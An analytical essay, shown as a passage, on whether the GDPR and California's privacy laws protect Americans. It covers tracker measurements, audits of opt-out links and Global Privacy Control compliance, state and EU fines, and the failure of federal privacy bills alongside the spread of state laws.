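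European offices might also explain the puzzle about size. Large companies are more likely to have one, and Frankenreiter's regressions include traffic, the share of European visitors and industry, but not offices. If offices are what matters, large sites would look more generous simply because more of them have a European office. This is a guess, and testing it would require a dataset with all of these variables.

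The GDPR also covers the activities of a firm's European establishments, so a firm with a Dublin office might fear that the law reaches some of its dealings with Americans. Frankenreiter thinks the EU's highest court is unlikely to read the law so broadly, but a cautious company lawyer might not want to rely on that. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis looked for a fear of sanctions and found no support for it, but they considered a different risk, that a company might face penalties if its American policy somehow came to apply to people in the EU.

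The effect of this spillover on American law is uncertain. In the NYU Law interview, Davis says that GDPR-style policies could make a federal privacy statute easier to pass, since companies would already follow much of it, or could make reform less urgent.

### What a privacy policy leaves out

The figures so far measure only what companies promised. In April 2018 Facebook announced that it would use face recognition only if users turned the feature on. Users in the EU did have to opt in, but according to the US government's later complaint, the feature was on by default for many Americans. Facebook settled this and other allegations with the FTC in 2019 for $5 billion.

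Facebook's global promise did not guarantee equal treatment, but because the company had made it to Americans, American authorities could act when Facebook broke it. Frankenreiter relies on this possibility of enforcement when he treats privacy policies as a fair proxy for practice. The privacy professionals he interviewed informally thought gaps between policy and practice were small, and all of them dismissed the idea that a company that reserves rights for Europeans would quietly honour them for others.

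Privacy professionals have some stake in saying that companies keep their word. Their second point is more persuasive, because a company that specifies "EEA user" presumably means only those users.

Identical privacy rights can protect people differently depending on who can enforce them. An American who thinks Google has ignored a deletion request cannot take the matter to a European regulator. Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook moved its users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its European subsidiary to an American one. Some commentators think it did this mainly to keep those users outside GDPR enforcement, even as it advertised the same protections for everyone.

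Privacy policies can also fail to reflect improvements. A company can easily limit a right to deletion by country because a person has to ask for it, but it is harder to limit changes to a website's code that way. If the company removes an advertising tracker from its pages altogether, every visitor benefits, even if the company doesn't update its policy.

### Fewer trackers, for a few months

When a browser opens a web page, it usually also contacts other companies' servers, which supply things such as advertisements, videos and visitor statistics. Any of these companies could collect data about the visitor. A company that sends back a cookie, a small file that stays on the device, can recognise the same device later.

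Peukert and colleagues used a public archive that automatically loads homepages about twice a month and records these contacts. They followed 110,706 sites from May 2017 to November 2018 through 33 snapshots, 21 before the GDPR took effect and 12 after. The average site contacted between 15 and 16 outside domains, of which six or seven set cookies.

They then sorted the sites by the location of the firm and of its audience, and estimated how far the numbers dropped just after 25 May, allowing for the earlier trend:

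| Firm | Audience | Outside domains | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside the EU | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | In the EU | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The estimates are precise. In the bottom row, where the GDPR does not apply, the 90% confidence interval for outside domains runs from −2.4% to −2.0%. The effect is also small, since a 2.2% drop for an average site in that group is about a third of one outside domain.

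The sites in the bottom row, 62% of the total, are from all over the world, so 2.2% is not an estimate for American sites specifically. But the archive's computers were in California, so every figure in the table describes what a site did when opened from there. That makes the data useful for learning about Americans, but less useful for measuring how Europeans fared, since a site could have shown them something else.

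It also changes how to read the third row. Peukert and colleagues class these firms as subject to the GDPR, but the firms have duties under it only to their European visitors, and the visitor in these measurements was in California. When an American news site with readers in France contacted fewer trackers for a Californian, it did more than the GDPR required. By that reasoning, the drops of 4.5% and 7.0% are also mostly spillover, and they are probably more relevant to large American sites than the bottom row is.

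Differentiation costs could explain the third row, because those firms had two audiences. They explain the bottom row less well, because a site with no European audience would not need a second version. Peukert and colleagues suggest that such firms may have wanted to keep the option of entering the EU, or to prepare for similar laws at home. Some may have worried that the GDPR covered them, which was hard to rule out in 2018. Their suppliers could also have made the change, since an advertising company that dropped one of its partners would lower the count on every site that used the company. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

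The reduction did not last long outside Europe. The number of outside domains resumed its upward trend almost at once. By mid-November 2018, firms outside the EU with European audiences were back to about their level just before the GDPR, and those without European audiences were well above theirs. In the bottom row, the average for the six months after 25 May was higher than for the year before, at 15.7 domains against 15.3.

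The effect on cookies lasted longer. In the three groups that Peukert and colleagues class as subject to the GDPR, the number of domains setting cookies stopped growing and stayed lower. In the fourth group, shown in the bottom row, it had returned to its old level by October. The number then fell in all four groups, around the time that Apple and Mozilla released browsers that blocked many tracking cookies. The archive did not use those browsers, so sites or their suppliers must have changed something themselves. The browser changes may have done more for Americans' privacy that autumn than the GDPR had done in the spring, but the only evidence is the timing.

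Among firms outside the EU with European audiences, the use of outside domains fell by nearly 5% for most sites but only about 1% for those in the global top 1,000. Privacy policies showed the reverse pattern, with large sites more likely to extend rights to Americans. A large company can extend a rarely used right at little cost, but it loses revenue when it removes advertising partners. A small site that has installed a few free tools and doesn't know what they collect can delete some of them.

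### The missing control group

A before-and-after study has to estimate what would have happened without the law, usually by looking at a group that the law did not affect. With the GDPR there may be no such group, because the question is whether the law affected everyone. Frankenreiter acknowledges this problem, as do Peukert and colleagues, and all are cautious about claiming cause and effect.

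The GDPR probably caused most of the sudden change in May 2018. The burst of rewriting of privacy policies that month was far bigger than at any other time in the two years studied, and much of the new text matched the GDPR's specific demands. Piracy sites, which generally ignore the law, did not significantly change their use of outside domains. Suppliers whose own policies had disclosed that they collected personal data lost about 6% of their connections relative to other suppliers, as one would expect if privacy law was the reason. Connections to Facebook fell much more after the GDPR took effect than after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, which makes the scandal a less likely explanation. The evidence is less helpful for the months after May, when much else was going on.

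*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) measured how much people used websites, with non-EU visitors to non-EU sites as the comparison group. If those sites had voluntarily complied with the GDPR, the comparison would understate the law's effect. The estimated effect did grow when the researchers excluded the sites most likely to have been exposed to the law. This is consistent with some spillover to sites the GDPR did not cover, but the evidence is indirect because the study measured visitors' behaviour, not their privacy.

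### Google's larger share of a smaller market

The GDPR may also have helped Google, the largest supplier of tracking tools. Peukert and colleagues estimate that connections to Google's services fell by about 2.4% after the law took effect. Many rivals lost more, so Google's share of all such connections rose by 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%. Its share rose by 1.4 points, from 39.4%, in analytics tools, which measure a site's visitors, and by 0.4 points, from 27.1%, in advertising. It fell in some other categories, such as video players.

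One likely reason is that websites share liability with their suppliers, so a supplier with a large legal department looks safer than a small supplier. Google can also ask for consent once and use it across many products.

These gains are modest, and the figures are worldwide, but American sites buy from the same suppliers as everyone else. If the trend was similar in the United States, slightly more of Americans' browsing passed through one company partly because of the GDPR, which does not protect them.

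### The same websites from ten countries

The 2018 studies can't show whether sites treat Americans and Europeans the same now. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, tested this by opening the same 525 globally popular sites from servers in ten countries, including Germany, Spain and the United States. The American server was in California. They clicked nothing, so they measured what a site does before the visitor makes any choice.

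The sites made 50.5% fewer connections to trackers on average when visited from the two EU countries than from the other eight locations. Visits from California and Australia produced the most connections. California's result fits its opt-out rule, since the test visitor never opted out.

The sites were the same, so the gap can't come from a difference between European and American companies. Many popular sites evidently detect where a visitor is and adjust their tracking to match, so for them the practice is divisible. Much of the gap seems to come from consent. On 36 of the sites, leaving the cookie banner alone reduced trackers by 48.5% for a visitor in Germany, so a German who clicks "accept" on everything loses much of the advantage.

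Yu and colleagues found that 28% of the sites showed a cookie banner in all ten countries, and they take this as a sign of a moderate Brussels effect. That reading may be generous, because Brazil, South Korea and several other countries in the study have consent rules of their own, so a company could have reasons besides European law to show a banner in most of them. A banner is also the easiest part of the GDPR to extend to other countries, and it protects nobody if the trackers load before the visitor has answered.

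They conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects people inside the EU and changes little for others. Their study covers a single period, so it can't show how the gap arose. It also covers very popular sites, which can best afford two systems, and small sites may well differ less by country. But Americans do most of their browsing on very popular sites, where the difference is now far larger than any reduction that reached Americans in 2018.

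## Audits and penalties: how far firms obeyed, and for whom

California lets companies sell an adult's data unless that person opts out, so much of the CCPA's practical value depends on what happens after someone does. The ten-country comparison of trackers could not measure this because its Californian visitor never opted out. Other researchers have checked whether websites offer an opt-out link and whether they respond to the browser signal that sends an opt-out request automatically.

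### The link on the homepage

A business that sells or shares personal information must normally put an opt-out link on its homepage. In the summer of 2020, half a year after the CCPA took effect, Van Nortwick and Wilson (2022), in *Setting the Bar Low*, found that link on 9,838 of 497,870 English-language homepages, about 2%. Because the law exempts most small sites, this figure isn't a compliance rate, but thousands of popular sites without the link were probably covered. Later that year the researchers loaded the same pages from Boston and California at the same time and found that some sites hid the link from people outside California.

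Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) ran a smaller and more careful test in *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*. Twice a month from January to July 2023, they visited 1,016 popular websites through connections in California, Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Illinois. Illinois had no comparable privacy law, so websites that showed a link there did more than the state required.

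Most companies showed the link to everybody, while a minority adjusted to each state's requirements. Of the 581 sites that showed the link in at least one state, 453 (78%) showed it in all five. Only nine (1.5%) showed it to Californians alone. Another 55 showed it only in California and Virginia, where privacy laws were already in force, and the number of sites showing it in Colorado jumped as that state's law neared its July start date.

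This is far more spillover than the studies of privacy policies found for the GDPR, but a link is easy to display. What happens after a visitor clicks it matters more, and Tran and colleagues did not test that systematically. They did try Walmart's link from Illinois. It led to a form that asked for the visitor's state, and anyone who chose Illinois learned that such requests were not available there and that Walmart was advocating a national law. The 78% is best read as an upper limit on the share of these sites that gave everyone the right itself.

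Compliance inside California was weaker than the spread of the link might suggest. Tran and colleagues identified 496 sites whose owners were very likely covered, because they were American companies with revenue of at least $25 million. On 147 of these sites (30%), no link ever appeared to a Californian visitor. The owners of 43 stated in their privacy policies that they did not sell personal information, which would exempt them from posting the link. Another 37 sites offered a way to opt out only in the privacy policy, and 41 did not mention the CCPA or opt-out rights anywhere. Altogether, about a fifth of the covered companies had no link and did not claim to be exempt. A few of them may have lawfully relied on the browser signal instead, which the amended law allows if the business handles it smoothly.

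Charatan and Birrell (2023), in *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back*, followed 25,000 popular sites for a year from November 2022 and found that 24% of the sites that had offered an opt-out link before the CPRA took effect later offered no way to opt out. They attribute this to the CPRA, which raised one of the CCPA's thresholds from 50,000 consumers or households to 100,000 and so released some businesses from their duties. If they are right, the change worked like a small repeal, and many companies withdrew the opt-out once they no longer had to offer it. Tran and colleagues are sceptical because outsiders can't see how many Californians' data a company handles, so a site that dropped its link may no longer have been covered by the law or may have been breaking it.

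Even a lawful opt-out link has little effect if few people use it. Charatan and Birrell cite an earlier experiment in which 1.4% of visitors opted out when the link was at the bottom of the page, where it usually is, and 12.2% did so when a banner offered the choice.

### What happens when a browser sends the signal

The Global Privacy Control (GPC) lets people opt out without searching each website for a way to do so. When it is on, the browser adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to every request it sends to a website and lets scripts on the page read the setting. The signal means that the visitor does not want the site to sell or share their data. It does not request deletion or stop the site from using the data itself, and it contains no information about who the visitor is or where they live. Brave and DuckDuckGo turn it on by default and Firefox has a setting for it, but Chrome and Edge users have had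 to install an extension. A California law will require browsers to offer such a setting from January 2027.

Because researchers can't watch what a company does with data on its own servers, they rely on a record that many sites keep for advertisers. In the older of two industry formats, this record is a four-character code whose third character changes from N to Y when a visitor opts out. Charatan and Birrell loaded each site twice, first with GPC off and then on, and counted the site as respecting the signal if the code changed. They acknowledge that this method misses sites that keep no such code, and that a site could change the code and still sell the data.

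*Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the check to four kinds of record and 11,708 sites. About a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data had at least one of the four. Among those, every available record showed the visitor's opt-out on 44% of sites in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April 2024. So only about 15% of the sites that appeared to sell or share data demonstrably registered the opt-out. The true compliance rate could be much higher, because the other 85% includes sites with none of the four records as well as sites that failed.

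The newest academic figures are similar. For *One String to Rule Them All* (2026), Aziz and Wilson visited 7,896 popular sites from Californian addresses between August and November 2025. With GPC on, 46.6% of the sites that used the older code recorded an opt-out, as did 47.2% of those that used its newer replacement. The rate for the newer code had improved from the 15% that an earlier study found in April 2024. Previous studies of the older code had found rates from 12.5% to 50%, on different samples.

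Aziz and Wilson also found that the choice mostly did not reach the companies that collect the data. In their baseline visits, 82.7% of the advertisers they observed never received either code from any site. After an opt-out, 57% to 64% of sites, depending on the method, loaded fewer tracking pixels (invisible images that report a visit), but only 5% to 7% stopped loading them altogether. Clicking "reject" in a site's own privacy tool worked better than the browser signal.

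This evidence doesn't prove that any particular site broke the law. The CCPA lets a business keep sending data to a company that acts only as its service provider, and the contracts that would show whether a company qualifies are private. An advertiser could also learn of the opt-out through a format the researchers didn't recognise. But Aziz and Wilson found that only about 15% of advertising companies ever tried to read any of the standard signals, so this probably excuses few of them.

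Nobody repealed or overrode the CCPA in these years, and voters had amended it to make it stronger. Yet in late 2025, nearly six years after it took effect, more than half of the sites that could be tested did not register the plainest opt-out available. A privacy law can evidently last for years without most firms fully obeying it, so its survival is weak evidence of how much protection people get.

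### webXray's audit and its maker's interest

A commercial audit published in April 2026 drew more attention than any of the academic work. The privacy firm webXray loaded 7,587 websites popular in California, with and without the GPC opt-out signal, according to MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026). It reported that 55% of the sites set advertising cookies after an opt-out, and that Google failed to honour the signal 87% of the time. PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies* reports the firm's estimate of $5.8 billion in total liability. 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out* reports that all three companies disputed the findings.

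webXray has something to gain from a high number. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that the company, whose founder used to be a privacy engineer at Google, markets its tool to lawyers looking for violations to sue over, and to businesses worried about their own compliance. Both groups are likelier to buy if violations look common and expensive.

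The measurement is credible because anyone with a browser can repeat it and because it roughly matches the findings of researchers with no commercial interest in the result. The legal conclusion is weaker, because the CCPA restricts the sale and sharing of data, not the setting of cookies. A cookie that appears after an opt-out is a reason to investigate but does not by itself prove a violation. The $5.8 billion figure is therefore best ignored, but the 55% is still useful as a sign that opting out often changes little.

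### Whose signal counts

All these audits used Californian connections, so they don't show whether a site also obeys the signal from someone in Ohio. The best evidence on this spillover is a letter that the US senator Ron Wyden (2026) sent to state enforcers in August. Wyden wrote that some of the largest American companies honour GPC from every visitor, while others guess each visitor's location from the internet address and ignore the signal unless it seems to come from a state that requires them to obey it.

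The choice often depends on the vendor, because many sites buy software to manage privacy choices. Three vendors (Osano, Usercentrics and Transcend) told Wyden's office that they honour the signal from everyone. Others let the site decide. OneTrust, by far the most common of the four products that Aziz and Wilson looked for, plans to show visitors when it has rejected their signal and to ask where they live if they seem to be out of state.

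Wyden argues that honouring every signal is the practical course. A company that sorts visitors by location will wrongly ignore Californians who are travelling or using a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, and California forbids businesses to demand proof of identity before an opt-out. No GPC case had depended on a visitor's residence by the end of July 2026, according to a Congressional Research Service memorandum attached to the letter, so the risk from sorting by location has been small in practice. In the Sephora and Healthline cases, investigators sent the signals themselves. Minnesota's law allows companies to rely on a visitor's internet address to determine residence.

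By the memorandum's count, at least fifteen states have passed laws that let residents opt out with a universal signal, and the number is growing. Each new law makes it slightly more trouble for a firm to honor the signal in some states and not others.

From the start, a few companies offered privacy rights to people outside the places the laws covered. In May 2018 Microsoft said it would extend the GDPR's main rights to consumers worldwide, and in November 2019 it said it would honour the CCPA's core rights throughout the United States. Mozilla announced soon afterwards that Firefox users anywhere could have the usage data their browsers had sent to the company deleted. Apple had given Americans its tool for downloading personal data in 2018, some months after Europeans got it.

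It is unclear whether Microsoft still keeps its promise in full. Its online dashboard, where people can view and delete some of their data, was open to account holders everywhere. The rest is hard to check from outside, because someone would have to file the same requests from several states and compare the answers. Tran and colleagues planned a test of this kind for opt-outs, with consumers in California and Illinois. If Microsoft's advertising business ignores opt-outs from California, as webXray alleges in its audit and Microsoft disputes, equal treatment gives people in other states less protection than the promise suggests.

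### California's penalties

Enforcement began slowly. The Attorney General's first GPC case, against the cosmetics retailer Sephora, ended in August 2022, and the next GPC settlement listed in the memorandum came almost three years later. The California Privacy Protection Agency, now called CalPrivacy, fined Honda in March 2025 for making opt-outs harder than the law allows. Cases then became more frequent. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists twelve orders from September 2025 to August 2026, but only four involved the CCPA, and most of the others involved a separate law on data brokers.

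The table shows the larger penalties among these cases, with Honda and the clothing company Filson for comparison.

| Date | Company | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | Attorney General | $1.2 million |
| March 2025 | Honda | CalPrivacy | $632,500 |
| July 2025 | Healthline | Attorney General | $1.55 million |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply | CalPrivacy | $1.35 million |
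| February 2026 | Disney | Attorney General | $2.75 million |
| February 2026 | PlayOn Sports | CalPrivacy | $1.1 million |
| May 2026 | General Motors | Attorney General | $12.75 million |
| October 2026 | Lyft | Attorney General | $1.8 million |
| November 2026 | FedEx | CalPrivacy | nearly $3 million |
| November 2026 | Hertz | CalPrivacy | $1.55 million |
| November 2026 | Filson | CalPrivacy | $218,000 |

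These penalties total about $28 million over four years, and General Motors accounts for nearly half. Most of the cases concern failures that the audits had already shown to be common. FedEx allegedly shared website visitors' information with advertisers without telling the visitors or letting them opt out, according to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*. Hertz allegedly did not process opt-out signals from browsers, as Smalley (2026) reports in *California fines Hertz $1.5 million for breaking state data privacy law*. Disney accepted the signal but applied it only to the device and streaming service in use, even when the viewer had logged in to an account that covered several.

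The California Attorney General (2026) accused General Motors of illegally selling the location and driving data of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers, a more serious allegation than a broken opt-out. If 200,000 people were affected, the maximum penalty would have been $500 million, at $2,500 per violation and one violation per person. The company settled for less than 3% of that.

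Help Net Security's *General Motors to pay $12.75 million over driver data sales* reports that prosecutors put General Motors' nationwide revenue from the sales at about $20 million. California has roughly an eighth of the country's population, so Californians' data may have brought in $2 million or $3 million. The penalty is several times that, but companies choose practices like this for the whole country, and $12.75 million is less than the nationwide revenue. One state's fines can make a practice unprofitable in that state and still leave it profitable overall, which gives the company a reason to stop only there.

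### European fines

European regulators have imposed far larger penalties. These are the main GDPR fines on American companies up to the end of 2024:

| Year | Company | Regulator | Fine | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Google | France | €50 million | Consent to personalised advertising |
| 2021 | Amazon | Luxembourg | €746 million | Targeted advertising |
| 2021 | WhatsApp | Ireland | €225 million | Information given to users |
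| 2022 | Instagram | Ireland | €405 million | Children's data |
| 2023 | Facebook and Instagram | Ireland | €390 million | Legal ground for personalised advertising |
| 2023 | Meta | Ireland | €1.2 billion | Transfers of Europeans' data to the United States |
| 2024 | Uber | Netherlands | €290 million | Transfers of drivers' data to the United States |
| 2024 | LinkedIn | Ireland | €310 million | Targeted advertising |

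Meta's €1.2 billion fine was about a hundred times what General Motors paid California. But it was only around 1% of Meta's revenue for the previous year, and the GDPR allows fines of up to 4%. Meta and Amazon both appealed their largest fines.

### Who benefited from the orders

A large European fine on an American company does not necessarily change how the company treats Americans. After Ireland fined WhatsApp, the company rewrote its privacy policy for Europeans. After the €390 million decision and further pressure from regulators and courts, Meta let Europeans choose between agreeing to personalised advertising and paying for a version without it, but it did not offer Americans that choice. The €1.2 billion decision also included an order to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, which changed little even in Europe because a new agreement between the EU and the US gave Meta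 a new legal basis for the transfers before the deadline.

California's orders are also mostly local, because the CCPA defines a "consumer" as a resident of the state. *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026), from the Attorney General's office, describes a settlement under which Lyft must add an opt-out to its app and tell California consumers about their right. The terms do not require Lyft to honour a request from Nevada. Hertz must test its opt-outs and review new trackers. It could repair one system for the whole country, which would benefit everyone, or apply the repair only to visitors from California.

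Filson's case may be the most likely to help people outside California. Smalley reports that the company must stop all device-based sales and sharing of consumers' information with advertising technology companies within 30 days. Under the theory of differentiation costs, a fairly small retailer might find it easier to remove the trackers from its site than to keep them for the other 49 states. An audit from another state could test that prediction.

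The General Motors settlement bars the company from selling driving data to data brokers for five years, according to Bloomberg Government's *General Motors to Pay $12 Million to End Driver Data Probe* (2026). Drivers in other states have similar protection from the FTC, which finalised its own order against the company in January, according to CyberInsider's *California hits GM with record $12.75M fine for selling driver location data*. General Motors had stopped the sales in March 2024, before either order, after newspaper reports caused an outcry among its customers.

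A case under one state's law can produce a nationwide change if the parties agree to one. In 2022, Clearview AI, which built a face recognition database from photographs on the web, settled a suit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union under Illinois's biometric privacy law. Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on selling database access to most private companies. The ban applies even in states that have no such law, and a court can enforce it, unlike a company's voluntary decision to treat everyone alike.

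## The legislative record: why privacy rules lasted while federal bills failed

A settlement like Clearview's can bind one company across the whole country. Since 2022, members of Congress have written three major privacy bills that would have bound every company and overridden most state privacy laws. None has reached a vote of the full House.

### Three federal bills

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 came closest to becoming law. *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (Kerry, 2026) traces the bill to talks among the top Democrat and Republican on each of the House and Senate commerce committees. Three of the four backed the result. Under the bill, companies could have collected only the data they needed for a product or service, or for listed purposes such as security. They could not have used data to discriminate, and people would have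 had a limited right to sue over violations. In return, the bill would have overridden most general state privacy laws. It would have left some other state laws in place, including Illinois's biometric privacy law.

On 20 July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ADPPA by 53 votes to 2. Both opponents were California Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, a San Franciscan who controlled the House's agenda as Speaker, then declined to schedule a floor vote because California's leaders objected to losing parts of the state's law. The bill might well have passed the House otherwise. A coalition of 48 advocacy groups had asked Pelosi to bring it up, and Kerry spoke to influential Californian members who were willing to defy her if it came to a vote. Its prospects were worse in the Senate, where Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell was the only negotiator who had not signed on. She thought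 the enforcement provisions were too weak.

In 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then chaired the House committee, produced the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). According to Quinlan, it would have preempted state laws very broadly, including Illinois's biometric law and Washington State's health data law. A subcommittee approved the bill in May, but it collapsed before the full committee could vote in June. McMorris Rodgers had dropped its civil rights provision to placate some Republicans, and lost the support of Democrats and many advocacy groups as a result. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, opposed letting people sue. It also became known that House Republican leaders would not take the bill up.

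House Republicans gathered views for their own bill in 2025 and introduced it, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. Kerry calls it a composite of state laws, close to their lowest common denominator. Companies could collect whatever is relevant to the purposes they disclose, so a vague privacy policy would permit a great deal of collection. Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the act, and it would displace state laws that relate to its provisions. StateScoop's *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws* (2026) reports that members divided along party lines at a June hearing. Democrats objected that the bill would wipe out stronger state laws, such as California's Delete Act, which lets residents send a single request telling all registered data brokers to delete their data.

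By early December 2026 neither chamber had passed a comprehensive privacy bill, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Congress can pass narrower privacy laws, however. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's summary of a tracker kept by the privacy association IAPP, lists 49 federal proposals up to September, two of which became law. One deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent, and the other restricts credit bureaus from selling mortgage applicants' details.

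Preemption explains the ADPPA's failure in 2022 fairly well, at least in the House. It doesn't explain why APRA failed in 2024, because the Republicans who stopped it generally want federal law to override state law. They objected to private lawsuits and, in some cases, to the civil rights provision. In 2020, Kerry and his colleagues proposed giving business preemption in exchange for strong consumer protections and some right to sue. The ADPPA was roughly that trade, and its 53 votes show that it can attract both parties. The SECURE Data Act keeps preemption but drops the right to sue, so Democrats have little reason to accept it.

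The trade also gets harder as more states pass privacy laws. Five states had comprehensive laws when the committee voted in 2022, and 23 have them now. Kerry expects more legislators and state officials to resist a federal bill that would reduce their constituents' protections.

But state laws have also given supporters of preemption a text to work from. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who now chairs the House committee, said at the June hearing that his state's law was the model for the bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*. A Republican legislature and a Democratic governor had agreed on that law, which Guthrie took as a sign that the federal version could be bipartisan. So representatives of a state with its own privacy law do not necessarily oppose preemption, and may be happy with a federal law that resembles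 theirs.

### How California protected its law

California's legislature passed the CCPA to keep a privacy initiative off the November 2018 ballot. By that spring Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had paid to gather enough signatures to qualify the initiative. It would have let people sue over violations, and the legislature could have amended it only with 70% majorities in both houses. Mactaggart offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed an acceptable law by 28 June, the deadline for withdrawal. Legislators wrote and passed the CCPA in about a week, with no votes against. Many technology companies disliked the bill but preferred it to the initiative because the legislature could later amend it by a simple majority.

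Business groups pressed for such amendments in 2019. Mactaggart responded with a second initiative, the CPRA, which 56% of voters approved in 2020. Under California's constitution, the legislature cannot amend or repeal a law passed by voters unless voters agree or the law itself allows it. The CPRA allows amendments by simple majority, but only if they are consistent with and further its purposes. The legislature can therefore add a privacy right with an ordinary bill, but to abolish the right to opt out, it would have to win a statewide vote or defend the change in court.

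The protection has gaps. One of the CPRA's stated purposes is to strengthen privacy "while giving attention to the impact on business and innovation", so a business lobbyist could argue that a modest exemption furthers the law. The limits also apply only to the statute, not to the regulations under it. In 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions after businesses and Governor Gavin Newsom objected.

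The agency also helps protect California's privacy law. The CPRA set aside $10 million a year for it, adjusted for the cost of living. The governor, the attorney general and the leaders of the two legislative houses share the appointments to its five-person board, which makes it hard for any one of these officials to neutralise the agency. In July 2022 the board voted to oppose the ADPPA. Most state privacy laws have no comparable body, with its own staff and budget, to defend them when Congress proposes to override them.

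None of this binds Congress, because federal law overrides ballot measures just as it does other state laws. California therefore depends on its representatives in Washington. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer whom Quinlan interviewed, attributes the failure of some past bills partly to lawmakers from California and other states who opposed preemption. But Pelosi could stop a bill alone only because she was Speaker, and she lost that post in January 2023. The delegation isn't united either, since Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is among the sponsors of the SECURE Data Act (U.S. Congress, *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act*, 2026).

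California has lost a fight over federal preemption before. In 2003 it passed a law that banned commercial email to people who had not agreed to receive it and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. That December, about two weeks before the law was due to take effect, Congress overrode most of it with the CAN-SPAM Act. The federal law lets companies send such email until the recipient opts out, and gives recipients no right to sue.

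### What the other states enacted

CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology and communications firms, counts 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont passed theirs in 2026, and none of those four is in force yet. According to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026), Louisiana's and Oklahoma's laws begin on 1 January 2027, Alabama's on 1 May 2027 and Vermont's on 1 January 2028. That leaves 19 in force in December 2026, the same number that JD Supra's *Data Privacy in 2026* gives after Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island joined the list in January. (Some counts are one higher because they include Florida, where most of the law applies only to certain companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.)

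No other state has adopted California's model or copied the GDPR. *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Francis, 2025) finds that 18 of the first 19 state laws follow the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Washington State legislators introduced in 2019 and several later years but never passed. Virginia enacted the first version in 2021, so people often call it the Virginia model. *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) places the four newest laws in the same group. By Francis's count, laws in this group covered about 108 million people before those four, and the CCPA covered about 39 million.

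Virginia's law differs from its two better-known predecessors as follows:

| | GDPR | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data | The company needs a legal ground | The company may use and sell it until the person opts out of sale | The company may use and sell it until the person opts out of sale |
| Sensitive data, such as health data | Off limits without explicit consent or another listed exception | The person may limit its use | The company needs consent |
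| Public enforcer | Independent authorities | Attorney General and a dedicated agency | Attorney General |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Yes | Only over certain data breaches | No |

Virginia's model is weaker than California's on enforcement but stricter on sensitive data. It also defines a sale of data more narrowly, as an exchange for money, while Colorado and California include exchanges for anything else of value. If a website lets an analytics firm keep its visitors' data in return for free software, Colorado could treat that as a sale, but Virginia would not. Virginians can separately opt out of targeted advertising.

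Francis offers two reasons why other states did not copy California. The CCPA was an awkward template because it kept changing, first through the CPRA and then through amendments and regulations, and companies lobbied for the alternative. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, went much further at the June hearing, testifying that technology companies wrote the Washington draft, took it to Virginia when it stalled, and then pushed it from state to state so they could present it to Congress as the consensus. She was there to oppose the federal bill, but the sequence of events fits her account.

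State laws modelled on Virginia's are now diverging. ArentFox Schiff's *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide* (2026) describes Republican legislatures that add exemptions and give companies a permanent right to fix a violation before the state can penalise them. Democratic states are instead broadening coverage and adding categories of sensitive data. Colorado and Connecticut had already added features from California, including the duty to obey browser opt-out signals.

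States have been much more reluctant to let individuals sue. Disagreement over this was the main reason Washington never passed its own bill. Vermont's legislature approved a right to sue in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill, partly to keep the state from becoming "a national outlier", according to IAPP's *US State Laws Report 2024* (2024). Massachusetts may go further. Its House voted 146 to 0 in June for a bill that would ban the sale of precise location data and allow private suits in some cases, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). CCIA's list of states that had enacted a law by mid-November did not include Massachusetts.

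### Sacramento or Brussels

Chander and colleagues argued in 2021 that California, more than the EU, prompted American privacy lawmaking. They point out that Europe had a general privacy law from 1995, but Americans showed little interest in one for more than twenty years. After California passed the CCPA, many states considered broad privacy bills, and members of Congress introduced eleven. These proposals resembled the CCPA more than the GDPR. Chander and colleagues give much of the credit to a small network of determined Californians. Schwartz, by contrast, had cited the CCPA as an example of the appeal of European ideas.

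The timing shows that the 1995 directive did not prompt American legislators to act, but it does not show what led to the bills of 2019. The GDPR took effect only a month before California passed the CCPA in 2018, so the bills could have been a response to either law or to the Cambridge Analytica scandal that spring.

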